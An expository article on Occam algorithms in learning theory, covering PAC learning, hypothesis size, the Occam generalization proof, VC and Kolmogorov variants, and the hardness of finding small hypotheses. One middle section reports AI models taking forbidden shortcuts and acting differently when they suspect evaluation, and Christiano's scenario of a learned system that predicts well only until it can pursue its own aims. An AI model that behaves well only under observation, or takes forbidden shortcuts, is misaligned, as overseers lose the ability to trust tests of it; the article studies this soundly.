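# Occam algorithms and what nearly smallest hypotheses guarantee

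## Learning from examples, hypothesis size and the question at issue

An Occam algorithm learns a rule from examples by returning a hypothesis that fits all of them and is not much larger than necessary. The name comes from Occam's razor, the maxim that one should prefer the simpler of two explanations that fit the facts. The idea belongs to computational learning theory, the branch of computer science that studies what can be learned with limited data and computing time. Valiant gave the field its central definition of learning in *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984). Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues proved in *Occam's Razor* (1987) that any efficient method of finding a nearly smallest hypothesis that fits the observations is enough for learning in Valiant's sense.

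The word "nearly" matters because finding the smallest hypothesis is often computationally infeasible. Some AI safety researchers have hoped that small size has a further benefit, because a small enough program might have no room for unwanted behavior. Whether a nearly smallest program would also have this benefit is a separate question, and stating it precisely requires definitions of learning and size.

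### Learning a rule from labeled examples

Suppose a learner has to recognize some kind of object from n yes-or-no attributes, such as whether it is red or whether it is metal. Each object is represented by a string of n bits, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. This string is called an *instance*, and there are 2ⁿ possible instances. The unknown rule that labels them is the *target*, also called the concept. In the running example, the target is a conjunction, a list of requirements that must all hold, such as "attribute 1 is yes and attribute 3 is no". The learner knows that the target is a conjunction but not which one. There are 3ⁿ candidates, since a conjunction can require each attribute to be yes, require it to be no, or leave it out.

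The learner receives a *sample* of m instances with their correct labels and returns a *hypothesis*, its guess at the target. A hypothesis is *consistent* if it gives the correct label for every instance in the sample.

Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, traces a simple method for finding a consistent hypothesis for conjunctions back to Valiant. The learner starts with all 2n possible requirements, a "yes" and a "no" for each attribute. No object can meet them all, since they contradict each other. The learner then goes through the positive examples (the ones with the label yes) and strikes out every requirement that an example fails. It ignores the negative examples. Take n = 4 and the target above, and let the first positive example be 1100. The learner strikes out four requirements, leaving "attributes 1 and 2 yes,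 attributes 3 and 4 no". If the next positive example is 1001, it also strikes out the requirements on attributes 2 and 4, and the hypothesis then matches the target.

The resulting hypothesis is always consistent with the sample. A positive example meets every requirement in the target, so the learner never removes a requirement that belongs there. The hypothesis is therefore at least as strict as the target, and it labels every negative instance correctly, inside the sample or outside it. It also labels the positive examples in the sample correctly, because the learner has removed every requirement they failed.

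Consistency concerns only the sample, but the goal of learning is to label new instances correctly. If the learner had stopped after 1100, its hypothesis would have been consistent with the sample but wrong on 1000, 1001 and 1101. The *error* of a hypothesis is the probability that it mislabels a new instance drawn from the same distribution as the sample. If all sixteen instances are equally likely, the error here is 3/16, or about 19%. If those three instances almost never occur, the same hypothesis has an error close to zero.

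Valiant's criterion for success has two tolerances. The largest acceptable error is ε, and the largest acceptable probability that the learner exceeds it is δ. A learner is *probably approximately correct*, or PAC, if for every target in the class, every distribution and every ε and δ above zero, it returns a hypothesis with error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. From here on, PAC refers to the efficient version, in which the number of examples and the running time must also stay within moderate bounds as n grows and the tolerances shrink, and the hypothesis must be quick to evaluate. We cannot set ε to zero because some instances may be too rare to appear in any sample of reasonable length, or δ to zero because any learner can see an unrepresentative sample. Servedio shows that the striking-out procedure needs only on the order of (n + log(1/δ))/ε examples, a tiny number compared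 with the 2ⁿ instances that exist.

All of this assumes that the examples in the sample, and the later examples on which the hypothesis has to perform, are drawn independently from the same probability distribution. It can be any distribution, and the learner need not know it. Servedio motivates the assumption with an animal that has learned which plants are good to eat in the savannah and then finds itself in a rain forest, where what it learned may be no use. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, calls the assumption the most serious drawback of the basic model. He writes that it fits a student who crams for an exam with last year's problems, but not a scientist who predicts phenomena unlike any yet observed. This limitation matters here because the unwanted behaviors discussed below might appear only when conditions change.

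### Three ways to measure size

A learner can easily be consistent with its sample by storing the whole sample in a table and answering no to everything else. Kearns and Vazirani (1994), in the textbook chapter *Occam's Razor*, say that such a table takes n + 1 bits per example, where n is the number of attributes, and expect no predictive power from it. The table differs from a conjunction in *size*, the length in bits of a hypothesis's description. With n = 1,000 there are 2,000 possible requirements, and 11 bits are enough to pick one out, so a conjunction of two requirements takes about 22 bits. A table of 500 examples takes 500,500 bits, and it gets longer with each new example.

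Much of the theory concerns how quantities like these grow. A quantity grows *polynomially* in n if some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, bounds it. It grows *exponentially* if it grows like 2ⁿ. At n = 100, n² is ten thousand and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. Aaronson compares the difference to that between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book. Computer scientists call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows polynomially. A problem is *NP-hard* if an efficient algorithm for it would yield an efficient algorithm for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Nearly all complexity theorists assume that no NP-hard problem has an efficient algorithm, though nobody has proved it.

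Description length counts only what it takes to write a hypothesis down, so a hypothesis with a short description can still run for an enormously long time. A Turing machine is an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a short table of rules, and the busy beaver problem is to find the machine of a given size that runs longest before it stops. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proved that the record for machines with five internal states and two symbols is 47,176,870 steps. There are 16,679,880,978,201 such machines, so 44 bits are enough to identify any one of them. A sixth state raises this to 56 bits, and one six-state machine runs for more than 2↑↑↑5 steps before stopping. That number is a tower of powers of two whose height is the value of another tower, of 65,536 twos. According to Quanta Magazine's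 *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025), even the tower notation, written out in full, would not fit in the universe.

So a limit on description length hardly limits computation. Boolean circuits behave differently. In *Computational Complexity*, Arora and Barak (2007) define a *Boolean circuit* as a diagram without loops in which the input bits feed into *gates*. Each gate computes the AND or OR of two bits, or the NOT of one, and passes the result to later gates or to the output. Here, a circuit's size is its number of gates; Arora and Barak also count the n inputs. The rule "attribute 1 is yes and attribute 3 is no" needs one NOT gate and one AND gate, and a conjunction of k requirements needs at most 2k − 1 gates.

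Because there are no loops, each gate computes once per input, so a circuit of s gates performs s elementary operations. It also has a short description, which lists each gate's type and the gates or inputs that feed it. If the circuit uses all its inputs, there are at most about s of them, so naming a source takes about log s bits and the full list takes about s log s. Barak goes through this calculation in the textbook chapter *Code as data, data as code*. For a thousand gates, the description takes some tens of thousands of bits. A limit on circuit size therefore limits both description length and computation.

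Running time alone would not do this. A program can carry a very large table and quickly look up one entry per input, but a circuit for the same job generally needs gates for the entire table. For a fixed program, though, running time does limit the number of gates needed. Arora and Barak describe a construction that turns T steps of a Turing machine into a circuit of roughly T log T gates. Unlike a program, which accepts inputs of any length, the circuit handles only the length it was built for.

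Small circuits are also too few to compute most labelings. There are 2^(2ⁿ) ways to label all the instances over n attributes, and Arora and Barak show by counting that when n is at least 100, almost all of these labelings require at least 2ⁿ/(10n) gates.

### What small size might buy

Small size might make a hypothesis *generalize*, meaning that it has low error on new examples. If only a few hypotheses are small, a bad one among them is unlikely to agree with a long random sample by luck. Blumer and colleagues turned this intuition into a theorem, which holds even for hypotheses considerably larger than the smallest.

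The other property is *exclusion*, which means that no hypothesis within the permitted size shows a given unwanted behavior on any input, including inputs that the distribution never produces. Generalization only concerns probability, so a hypothesis can generalize and still be wrong on rare instances.

In Nelson Goodman's riddle, which Aaronson discusses, every emerald seen so far fits the rule that emeralds are green, but fits equally well the rule that they are green until the start of 2030 and blue afterwards. In plain English, the rule with the date is longer. The hope is that such additions always make a rule longer, so that a tight limit on size excludes them.

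The same thing can happen in the running case with four attributes. Suppose a hypothesis follows the target except that it answers no whenever attributes 2 and 4 are both yes. It differs from the target on one instance in sixteen, 1101, and is consistent with every sample that omits 1101. An input like 1101, on which a hypothesis departs from its usual behavior, is a *trigger*. The target takes two gates. The version with the trigger takes four, because its answer depends on all four attributes, so it needs three two-input gates to join them and at least one NOT. A limit of three gates therefore excludes this behavior, whatever the sample contains.

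In AI safety, the unwanted behavior is more elaborate. Christiano (2018), in *Open question*, imagined searching for an algorithm that predicted well in the past and relying on it in the future. The search might find a system with aims of its own that predicts well only because the search selects good predictors. Once conditions change and it no longer has that reason, it may use its "predictions" to pursue those aims instead. Christiano asked whether the smallest circuit for a task could be such a system. He suspected that it could not, since a smaller circuit could skip the reasoning about whether to predict well and simply predict. He deliberately measured size in gates, which limits compute. He was fairly sure that the problem does arise for Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that favors short programs however long they run, and he attributed this to "too much compute".

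Current AI systems sometimes act differently when they have signs of being under test, but the evidence is mixed and only partly matches Christiano's scenario. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports what it calls a very tentative experiment. Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs of one test environment, but in 7% when the prompt opened with a line that called the environment a benchmark. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the line made little difference (57% against 53%). The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's own finding that in 43% of audit transcripts for the related model Mythos 5.2, readings of the model's internal states linked a belief that it was under test to a choice it made. cheema also complains that Anthropic gives little idea of which way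 those choices shifted. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026), Hsu and Arnesen of OpenAI compared six models in safety evaluations and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the evaluations, which is the reverse of what one would expect from systems that behave well only under observation. Telling a model that it was under evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for, rightly or wrongly, made a large one. None of these measurements concerns a model's size or motives, but they do show that good behavior under one set of conditions is imperfect evidence about behavior under another. A guarantee that does not depend on the distribution of inputs would therefore be valuable.

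Christiano's question was about the smallest circuit, but a practical learner will seldom find the smallest consistent hypothesis. It can hope to find one with some *slack*, meaning one that is larger than the smallest by some amount. Generalization still holds with a good deal of slack, and the question is whether exclusion does too.

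## Occam algorithms and the proof that they generalize

According to *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, the term "Occam algorithm" comes from the 1987 paper *Occam's Razor* by Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth. Such an algorithm may return a "nearly smallest" hypothesis, which can be a good deal larger than the smallest one, but only up to a limit. Kearns and Vazirani define this limit precisely in their textbook chapter, also titled *Occam's Razor*.

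### What counts as nearly smallest

Let n be the number of attributes, m the number of examples in the sample, and size(c) the length in bits of the shortest description of the target c in the language that the learner uses for its hypotheses. Fix two constants, α ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ β < 1. A learner is an (α, β)-Occam algorithm if, for every sample of every target in the class, it returns a consistent hypothesis h with

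size(h) ≤ (n · size(c))^α · m^β.

An Occam algorithm is efficient if it also runs in time polynomial in n, m and size(c), and we consider only efficient ones here. The same α and β must work for all targets and all sample lengths.

The limit has to grow with size(c) because the shortest consistent hypothesis may be the target itself. It also grows with n because a description has to name attributes, and the names get longer as the number of attributes increases. The exponent α lets the limit grow polynomially in both. With α = 2, for example, it grows as the square of n · size(c). The factor m^β lets the hypothesis grow with the sample, but more slowly than the sample does. With β = 1/2, a hundred times as many examples permit a hypothesis ten times as long. Kearns and Vazirani chose such a loose limit because it makes an efficient search easier.

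The condition β < 1 rules out a learner that stores its sample in a table. In the earlier example with 1,000 attributes, a table takes 1,001 bits per example and a conjunction of two requirements takes 22 bits. If α = 1 and β = 1/2, the limit for that conjunction is 22,000 · √m bits. With 500 examples, the limit is about 492,000 bits, and the table is already too long at 500,500. With 50,000 examples, the limit is about 4.9 million bits and the table takes about 50 million. Other constants would change the sample size at which the table exceeds the limit, but it would still happen eventually, because the table grows in proportion to the number of distinct examples and the limit grows more slowly.

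A hypothesis h within the limit compresses the labels, because anyone who has the m unlabeled instances can recover all m labels from h, and for large m the description of h is much shorter than m bits. The definition does not involve probability, and the learner must meet the limit on any sample, even one that an adversary picked.

The limit is relative to the size of the target, whereas slack is relative to the size of the smallest consistent hypothesis, which can be smaller than the target when the sample is small. Suppose the target is again "attribute 1 is yes and attribute 3 is no", and the sample contains 1100, labeled yes, and 0100, labeled no. The hypothesis "attribute 1 is yes" fits both examples with one requirement instead of two. If the sample contained only negative examples, "always no" would fit, however complicated the target. The smallest consistent hypothesis is never larger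 than the target, because the target fits its own sample. So a learner that stays within a fixed polynomial of the smallest consistent hypothesis also meets a limit of this kind. The reverse does not hold, because a learner can meet the limit with a hypothesis far larger than the smallest consistent one.

Definitions of an Occam algorithm vary somewhat. *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms* (Keinath-Esmail, 2023) compares the original definition with one by Board and Pitt, who proved a partial converse to the theorem. Under their definition, the algorithm receives δ and the target's size as inputs, and the complexity of its output may grow polynomially in 1/δ. Keinath-Esmail shows that the converse holds without the dependence on δ.

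### The proof

Every efficient Occam algorithm is a PAC learner, provided its hypotheses are quick to evaluate. To prove this theorem, we fix a target, a distribution and a sample length m, and call a hypothesis *bad* if its error exceeds ε. We need to show that the learner returns a bad hypothesis with probability at most δ.

A bad hypothesis, chosen before the sample is drawn, labels a random example correctly with probability less than 1 − ε. The examples are independent, so it labels all m of them correctly with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). For ε = 0.01 and m = 1,000, (1 − ε)^m is about 0.00004.

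That figure does not apply directly to the learner's output, because the learner chooses a hypothesis to fit the sample after seeing it. Among a million bad hypotheses, as many as 43 would on average fit those 1,000 examples by luck, and a learner searching for a fit may well find one of them. The proof therefore covers every hypothesis the learner could return. It uses the *union bound*, the rule that the probability of at least one of several events is no more than the sum of their probabilities. If there are N possible outputs, the probability that any bad one fits the sample is at most N · e^(−εm). For a million hypotheses and 3,000 examples, this bound is below one in ten million. When no bad hypothesis fits, the learner must return a good one, because it always returns a hypothesis that fits.

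Now count the possible outputs. There are 2^L strings of L bits, so if every hypothesis takes L bits, it is enough that 2^L · e^(−εm) ≤ δ. Taking logarithms and solving for m gives

m ≥ (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

Juba and Basich (2015), in *Lecture 6*, also count the shorter strings. There are fewer than 2^(L+1) strings of at most L bits, so this adds one bit to the formula, which means 69 more examples when ε is 0.01.

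In an Occam algorithm L is not fixed, since the limit on length rises with m. Each new example therefore enlarges the set of candidates while making each bad candidate less likely to fit. The logarithm of the number of candidates grows like m^β, and the exponent εm grows like m. Because β is less than 1, the second eventually wins. Substituting the limit for L and solving again, Kearns and Vazirani obtain, for some constant a,

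m ≥ a · [ (1/ε) log(1/δ) + ( (n · size(c))^α / ε )^(1/(1−β)) ].

Since α and β are constants, this number is polynomial in n, size(c), 1/ε and 1/δ. The running time is polynomial in m, so it is polynomial in the same quantities, and the learner meets Valiant's criterion.

The proof uses the distribution only in defining "bad" and in assuming that the examples are drawn from it independently, so the result holds for every distribution. The proof does not rule out rare mistakes. When ε is 0.01, a hypothesis that errs on one input in a million is not bad, and it has about a 93% chance of fitting a sample of 70,000 examples.

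### What excess size costs

Suppose we want at most 1% error with 99% confidence, so ε = δ = 0.01. The formula requires about 70,000 examples if the learner's hypotheses take L = 1,000 bits, about 694,000 if they take 10,000 bits, and about 69 million if they take 1,000,000 bits, the square of the first length. Each additional bit adds about 69 examples, so a learner whose hypotheses are a thousand times longer than necessary keeps the same guarantee if it gets about a thousand times as much data.

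These numbers of examples are enough for any learner with outputs of the given length, though a particular learner may need far fewer. Raising the confidence by reducing δ from one in a hundred to one in a million takes only 921 more examples, whatever the value of L, whereas halving ε doubles the number required, or slightly more than doubles it if δ shrinks too.

Letting the hypothesis's length grow with the sample raises the number of examples needed more than allowing a larger fixed length does. The following table keeps ε = δ = 0.01 and sets (n · size(c))^α to 1,000, so the limit on the hypothesis's length is 1,000 · m^β bits.

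| β | Examples that suffice |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 70,000 |
| 1/4 | 2.8 million |
| 1/2 | 4.8 billion |
| 3/4 | 2.3 × 10^19 |
| 0.9 | 2.6 × 10^48 |

As β approaches 1, the exponent 1/(1 − β) in the sample bound goes to infinity, so the bound can be polynomial and still require more examples than anyone could collect. Kearns and Vazirani connect this growth to the intuition that a hypothesis loses predictive power as its length approaches that of the data. The argument fails at β = 1 because a learner allowed one bit per example has 2^m candidates, and 2^m · (1 − ε)^m never falls below 1 for any ε up to one half.

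For many classes, though, β can be zero. For instance, the striking-out procedure chooses among 3ⁿ conjunctions, so it needs at most (n ln 3 + ln(1/δ))/ε examples, or about 110,000 with 1,000 attributes and the same tolerances.

The theorem also helps in designing learners, because it reduces the task to finding a short hypothesis that fits the sample. Kearns and Vazirani use it for *decision lists*, which are sequences of rules such as "if attribute 4 is yes, answer no; otherwise, if attribute 2 is no, answer yes", with a default answer at the end. The learner looks for a condition that holds for at least one example in the sample and only for examples with the same label. It adds that condition to its list with that label as the answer, removes the examples the condition covers, and repeats until none are left. It can always find such a condition, because the first condition in the target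 list that applies to any remaining example qualifies. The resulting list may not be the shortest possible, but with n attributes it needs at most n + 1 conditions. For 1,000 attributes, each condition takes about 12 bits, so the whole list takes roughly 12,000 bits and about 830,000 examples are enough.

### Hypotheses with real-valued parameters

Counting fails when there are infinitely many hypotheses. Suppose instances are points on a line and each hypothesis is an interval that labels points inside it yes and points outside it no. The endpoints can be any real numbers, so no finite number of bits is enough to describe every interval. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (1989), dealt with such cases by replacing length with the *VC dimension*, which is the size of the largest set of points that a class of hypotheses can label in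 every possible way. Intervals can label two points in all four ways, but they can't label three points in all eight, because an interval that contains the outer two also contains the middle one. Their VC dimension is therefore 2. Unions of up to s intervals have VC dimension 2s.

In this version, the learner must return a consistent hypothesis in polynomial time. The set of all hypotheses it could return from m examples of targets of size at most s must have VC dimension at most p(s) · m^β, for some polynomial p and some β below 1. Blumer and colleagues summarize the idea as settling for "simpler rather than simplest" hypotheses.

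The proof introduces a hypothetical second sample of m examples so that it can count the labelings of 2m points, which are finite in number, instead of the hypotheses. If a bad hypothesis fits the first sample, it should still make about εm mistakes or more on the second, and when m is at least 2/ε, it makes at least εm/2 with probability above one half. The 2m examples are then shuffled at random between the two halves. If the hypothesis is wrong on at least εm/2 of them, the probability that these all land in the second half is at most 2^(−εm/2). Hypotheses that label the 2m points identically count as one, and a class of VC dimension d can label the points in at most (2em/d)^d ways once 2m is at least d, where e ≈ 2.718. For fixed d, this number is only polynomial in m. By the union bound over labelings, the probability that some bad hypothesis fits the first sample is at most 2 · (2em/d)^d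 · 2^(−εm/2), which shrinks toward zero as m grows.

This more general bound has much larger constants. Sakakibara (1990), in *Occam Algorithms for Learning from Noisy Examples*, gives both sample bounds. For a fixed VC dimension d, the dimension-based bound requires the larger of (4/ε) log(2/δ) and (8d/ε) log(13/ε) examples, with logarithms to base 2. For unions of three intervals, at ε = δ = 0.01, that is about 50,000 examples. At the same ε and δ, it requires 8.3 million examples for d = 1,000, while the other bound requires 70,000 for hypotheses of 1,000 bits.

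A class of N hypotheses has VC dimension at most log₂ N, since labeling d points in every possible way takes 2^d different hypotheses. Every learner that meets the limit on length therefore also meets the limit on VC dimension. Ehrenfeucht and colleagues showed that some dependence on d is unavoidable, since learning a class of VC dimension d can take more than (d − 1)/(32ε) examples.

### Counting with the target in hand

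If a learner writes its hypotheses in a wasteful notation, the limit on their length overstates how many different hypotheses it can output. *Sharpening Occam's Razor*, by Li, Tromp and Vitányi, removes this effect by using *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. The paper uses the complexity of the hypothesis given the target, which is the length of the shortest program that produces the hypothesis when given the target's description as input.

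The proof can use the target even though the learner does not know it, because the union bound is a step in the analysis. We fix a target, then count the outputs that could arise from it. Fewer than 2^k hypotheses have complexity below k given that target. The rest of the proof is the same as before, with k in place of L.

The striking-out procedure shows how much this can reduce the number of examples needed. Its output always contains every requirement in the target, so someone who knows the target only has to learn what the output includes about the other attributes. If there are 10,000 attributes and the target constrains 9,900 of them, about 3^100 outputs are possible instead of 3^10,000. At ε = δ = 0.01, the number of examples needed falls from 1.1 million to about 11,000. Li and colleagues conclude that for long targets this simple procedure has a better guarantee than Haussler's more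 sophisticated one, which uses a greedy search to keep the conjunction short.

Their other example is DNA sequencing, as practiced when they wrote. The target is a string of about 3 billion letters, and each example is a fragment of about 500 letters from a random place in it. A greedy algorithm repeatedly merges the two fragments with the largest overlap. The resulting string is probably at most twice as long as the shortest possible one, though they had proved only a factor of four. Writing out a string twice as long would take about 12 billion bits. Someone who knows the target can instead describe the merged string by the positions of a limited number of fragments and the way they join, which reduces the sample bound by a factor of about seven.

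The drawback is that no general procedure computes Kolmogorov complexity, so someone has to bound it for each learner with an argument like the two above. Li and colleagues regard the length-based version as a computable approximation to theirs.

### Mistakes in the sample

So far the learner has had to fit every example. Kearns and Vazirani also consider a learner that may mislabel up to a fraction ε/2 of its sample. A fixed bad hypothesis stays within this limit with probability at most e^(−εm/16), and the rest of the proof is unchanged. The bound on the sample size rises by a factor of 16, to about 1.1 million examples for 1,000-bit hypotheses. Allowing errors can still help, because a learner that doesn't have to fit a few of the examples may find a much shorter hypothesis.

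If the labels are unreliable, there may be no short hypothesis that fits them all. Sakakibara uses a model by Angluin and Laird in which each label is flipped independently with some probability η below one half. If η = 0.1, the target disagrees with about 10% of the sample, and a hypothesis with an error of 1% disagrees with about 10.8%. The learner can accept any hypothesis that disagrees with at most 10.4%, the midpoint, provided the sample is large enough to distinguish these two rates. For 1,000-bit hypotheses, that takes about 22 million examples, about 300 times as many as with clean labels.

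This calculation assumes that the learner knows η. Sakakibara states the theorem for a learner that knows only an upper bound on η and computes the threshold from that bound, but the argument fails if the bound is loose. With clean labels and an upper bound of 0.4, the learner could accept a hypothesis that is wrong 40% of the time.

A more general form drops all assumptions about where the disagreements come from. With probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis of L bits has an error of at most

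(its error rate on the sample) + √( (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2m) ).

Bringing the second term down to 0.01 for 1,000-bit hypotheses at δ = 0.01 takes about 3.5 million examples, because the number of examples needed now grows as 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (2025) credits Bagnall and Stewart with a computer-checked proof of this form. They proved it in the proof assistant Rocq in 2019 and used it to certify the performance of small neural networks.

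### Weights in place of a length limit

All these versions set one limit in advance and treat every hypothesis within it alike. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, describes a form in which each hypothesis has its own guarantee. Before seeing any data, assign each hypothesis h a weight P(h), so that the weights add up to at most 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis that is consistent with the sample satisfies

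error(h) ≤ ( ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ) ) / m.

The proof changes only in how it divides the permitted failure probability δ among the hypotheses. Each hypothesis h gets the share δ · P(h) instead of an equal share. If the error of h exceeds the bound, h fits all m examples with probability at most e^(−m · bound), which equals δ · P(h). The shares add up to at most δ.

To recover the connection with length, we choose a language in which no description is the beginning of another, and let P(h) be 2 to the power of minus the length of h in bits. The weights then add up to at most 1. With 100,000 examples and δ = 0.01, a consistent hypothesis of 100 bits has a guaranteed error of at most 0.07%, one of 1,000 bits at most 0.7%, and one of 10,000 bits at most 6.9%. Beyond about 144,000 bits, the bound exceeds 100% and is useless. We can use the formula without knowing the size of the target.

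Langford calls P a "prior" but keeps the quotation marks because the weights need not express anyone's beliefs. They can be any weights fixed in advance, which matters in the dispute over whether the theorem favors simple hypotheses at all. For decision trees, *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives equal weight to trees of the same shape that differ only in the names of their attributes. The main part of a tree's description length is then about one bit for each of the 2^d leaves of a tree of depth d, or 1,024 bits at depth 10.

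Without further information, the weighted bound cannot be improved much. Langford constructs learning problems in which the hypothesis with the fewest mistakes on the sample has an error at least as large as the bound with probability at least δ − δ², almost the full failure probability that the theorem allows. The hypotheses in this construction err independently of one another, which is the worst case for a union bound. If all the hypotheses were identical, the union bound would need to cover only one. Real problems lie between these extremes. In Langford's tests on standard data sets, the bound was always below 100%, and on some of the smaller sets it was tighter than the bound from holding back a fifth of the data for testing.

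Researchers now apply the same argument to much larger systems. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) assigns each neural network a weight based on its Kolmogorov complexity, so the guarantee depends on how far the trained network can be compressed and not directly on its number of parameters. *Requential Coding* (2026) computes such guarantees for language models, using a bound by Finzi and colleagues that also holds for text, where successive words are not independent. The bound limits the average loss per token (a word or word fragment), which is lower when the model gives more probability to the token that comes next. With 2 billion training tokens, the bound fell from 1.51 to 1.38 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) as the models grew from 1.7 million to 247 million parameters.

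*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) applies the counting argument to AI agents that do machine-learning research and repeatedly check their ideas against the same validation data, which might be expected to cause overfitting to those data. If the final model depends on the validation data only through a short message, the number of possible messages limits the number of possible models, however many attempts the agent made.

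## How close to the smallest hypothesis an efficient learner can get

The Occam theorem shows that any efficient method of finding a nearly smallest hypothesis is a learner, but it does not provide such a method. Whether one exists depends on the kind of hypothesis. For conjunctions, an efficient learner can find one whose size is within a logarithmic factor of the smallest. For finite automata and for circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates, if common assumptions in complexity theory and cryptography are correct, no efficient learner can meet even the loose size limit in the definition of an Occam algorithm.

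### Conjunctions with few requirements

The striking-out procedure often returns a needlessly long conjunction. If the target constrains 2 of 1,000 attributes and the instances are uniformly random, about 250 unnecessary requirements remain after the first three positive examples. In the textbook chapter *Occam's Razor*, Kearns and Vazirani shorten the conjunction by using the negative examples, which striking out ignores.

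The learner first strikes out requirements as before. It can then drop any of the remaining ones without harming its answers on the positive examples, since a shorter conjunction still accepts everything the longer one did. But the conjunction must also reject every negative example, so each negative example must fail at least one requirement that the learner keeps. A requirement *covers* the negative examples that fail it. The learner therefore needs a small group of requirements that together cover all the negative examples. This is the *set cover* problem of finding the fewest sets in a family that together contain every element.

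The greedy method for this problem picks the requirement that covers the most negative examples, sets those examples aside, and repeats with the rest until none are left. Suppose the smallest cover has k requirements. At any stage, those k requirements cover all the remaining examples between them, so at least one of them covers a share of 1/k or more. The greedy choice does at least as well. Each step therefore leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/k of the examples, and after i steps at most

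m · (1 − 1/k)^i < m · e^(−i/k)

of them remain. Once i reaches k ln m, this is below 1, so nothing remains. The learner keeps at most k ln m requirements, rounded up.

The requirements in the target survive the striking out and reject every negative example, so k is at most the number of requirements in the target. Kearns and Vazirani therefore give the bound as size(c) · log m, where size(c) counts requirements instead of bits. A conjunction that accepts all the positive examples can contain only requirements that survived, so k is also the length of the smallest consistent conjunction. The bound thus limits how many times longer the learner's conjunction can be than the smallest one. *Fitting and Learning Basis-Restricted Propositional Formulas* (ten Cate, 2026) gives the factor as 1 + ln m, which is about 10 for 10,000 examples. The same factor applies to conjunctions of more complicated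 conditions, as long as each condition involves at most a fixed number of attributes.

The greedy method can miss the optimum. For example, let the target be "attributes 1 and 2 are yes" and the positive examples be 1110 and 1111. Striking out leaves three requirements, that attributes 1, 2 and 3 are yes. Suppose there are six negative examples.

| Requirement | Negative examples it covers |
| --- | --- |
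| attribute 1 is yes | 0110, 0100, 0101 |
| attribute 2 is yes | 1000, 1001, 1010 |
| attribute 3 is yes | 0100, 0101, 1000, 1001 |

The learner starts with attribute 3, which covers four examples. It then needs both of the other requirements to cover the remaining two, 0110 and 1010. It returns all three requirements when two would be enough, and its hypothesis is wrong on 1100 and 1101.

Even so, the superfluous requirement covered four examples when the learner chose it, and only later choices made it unnecessary. The greedy learner adds a requirement only if it covers an example that the earlier ones missed, so every requirement it keeps rejects something in the sample. Striking out alone can keep a requirement that rejects nothing, because it removes only the requirements that some positive example fails.

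The shorter hypotheses reduce the amount of data needed. With 2 relevant attributes out of 1,000 and ε = δ = 0.01, the greedy learner keeps at most 20 requirements of 11 bits each, so about 16,000 examples are enough, compared with the bound of 110,000 for striking out. With a million attributes, the bounds are about 31,000 examples for the greedy learner and about 110 million for striking out.

The length of the hypothesis still grows with the sample size, though slowly. Kearns and Vazirani remove this dependence by stopping early, when fewer than εm/2 negative examples are left uncovered, which happens after k ln(2/ε) steps. For k = 2 and ε = 0.01, that is 11 requirements, however large the sample. The guarantee then relies on the version of the theorem that tolerates mistakes, which has a factor of 16 and here needs about 142,000 examples. Early stopping improves how the bound grows, but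 in a case of this size the shorter hypothesis requires a larger sample.

All this assumes that some conjunction fits the sample perfectly. Ten Cate cites a result by Feldman, Gopalan, Khot and Ponnuswami for samples that no conjunction with only "yes" requirements fits perfectly. Even if the best such conjunction is wrong on only a tiny fraction of the sample, no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find one that does noticeably better than a coin toss, unless P = NP (that is, unless every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve). Labels flipped at random are less harmful, and an efficient learner for conjunctions can handle them.

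### Why the exact minimum is out of reach

Finding the smallest consistent conjunction is NP-hard, because any set cover problem can be turned into a sample. The sample has one attribute for each set and one negative example for each element, with a 0 wherever the set contains the element and a 1 elsewhere. It also has one positive example of all 1s. The consistent conjunctions then correspond exactly to the covers, and the shortest conjunction to the smallest cover. So even for one of the simplest classes, an efficient learner can't always find the smallest hypothesis unless P = NP.

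This conclusion and the others below rest on unproven assumptions. Whether P equals NP was still an open question when Lance Fortnow wrote Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (December 3, 2026). Fortnow is confident that P ≠ NP but does not expect to live to see a proof. Several results need the slightly stronger assumption NP ≠ RP, meaning that efficient randomized algorithms cannot solve all NP problems either.

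### Decision trees

In a *decision tree*, the value of one attribute determines which attribute to check next, and every path ends in a leaf that gives the label. The tree's size is its number of leaves. Koch, Strassle and Tan had shown in earlier work that finding a tree of the optimal size is NP-hard. Their 2024 paper, *Superconstant inapproximability of decision tree learning*, extended this to finding a tree within any constant factor of the optimal size. For example, if an efficient learner could always find a tree with at most 100s leaves and a small enough constant error when the target has s leaves, then efficient randomized algorithms could solve every problem in NP. This holds even if the learner may request labels for instances it chooses.

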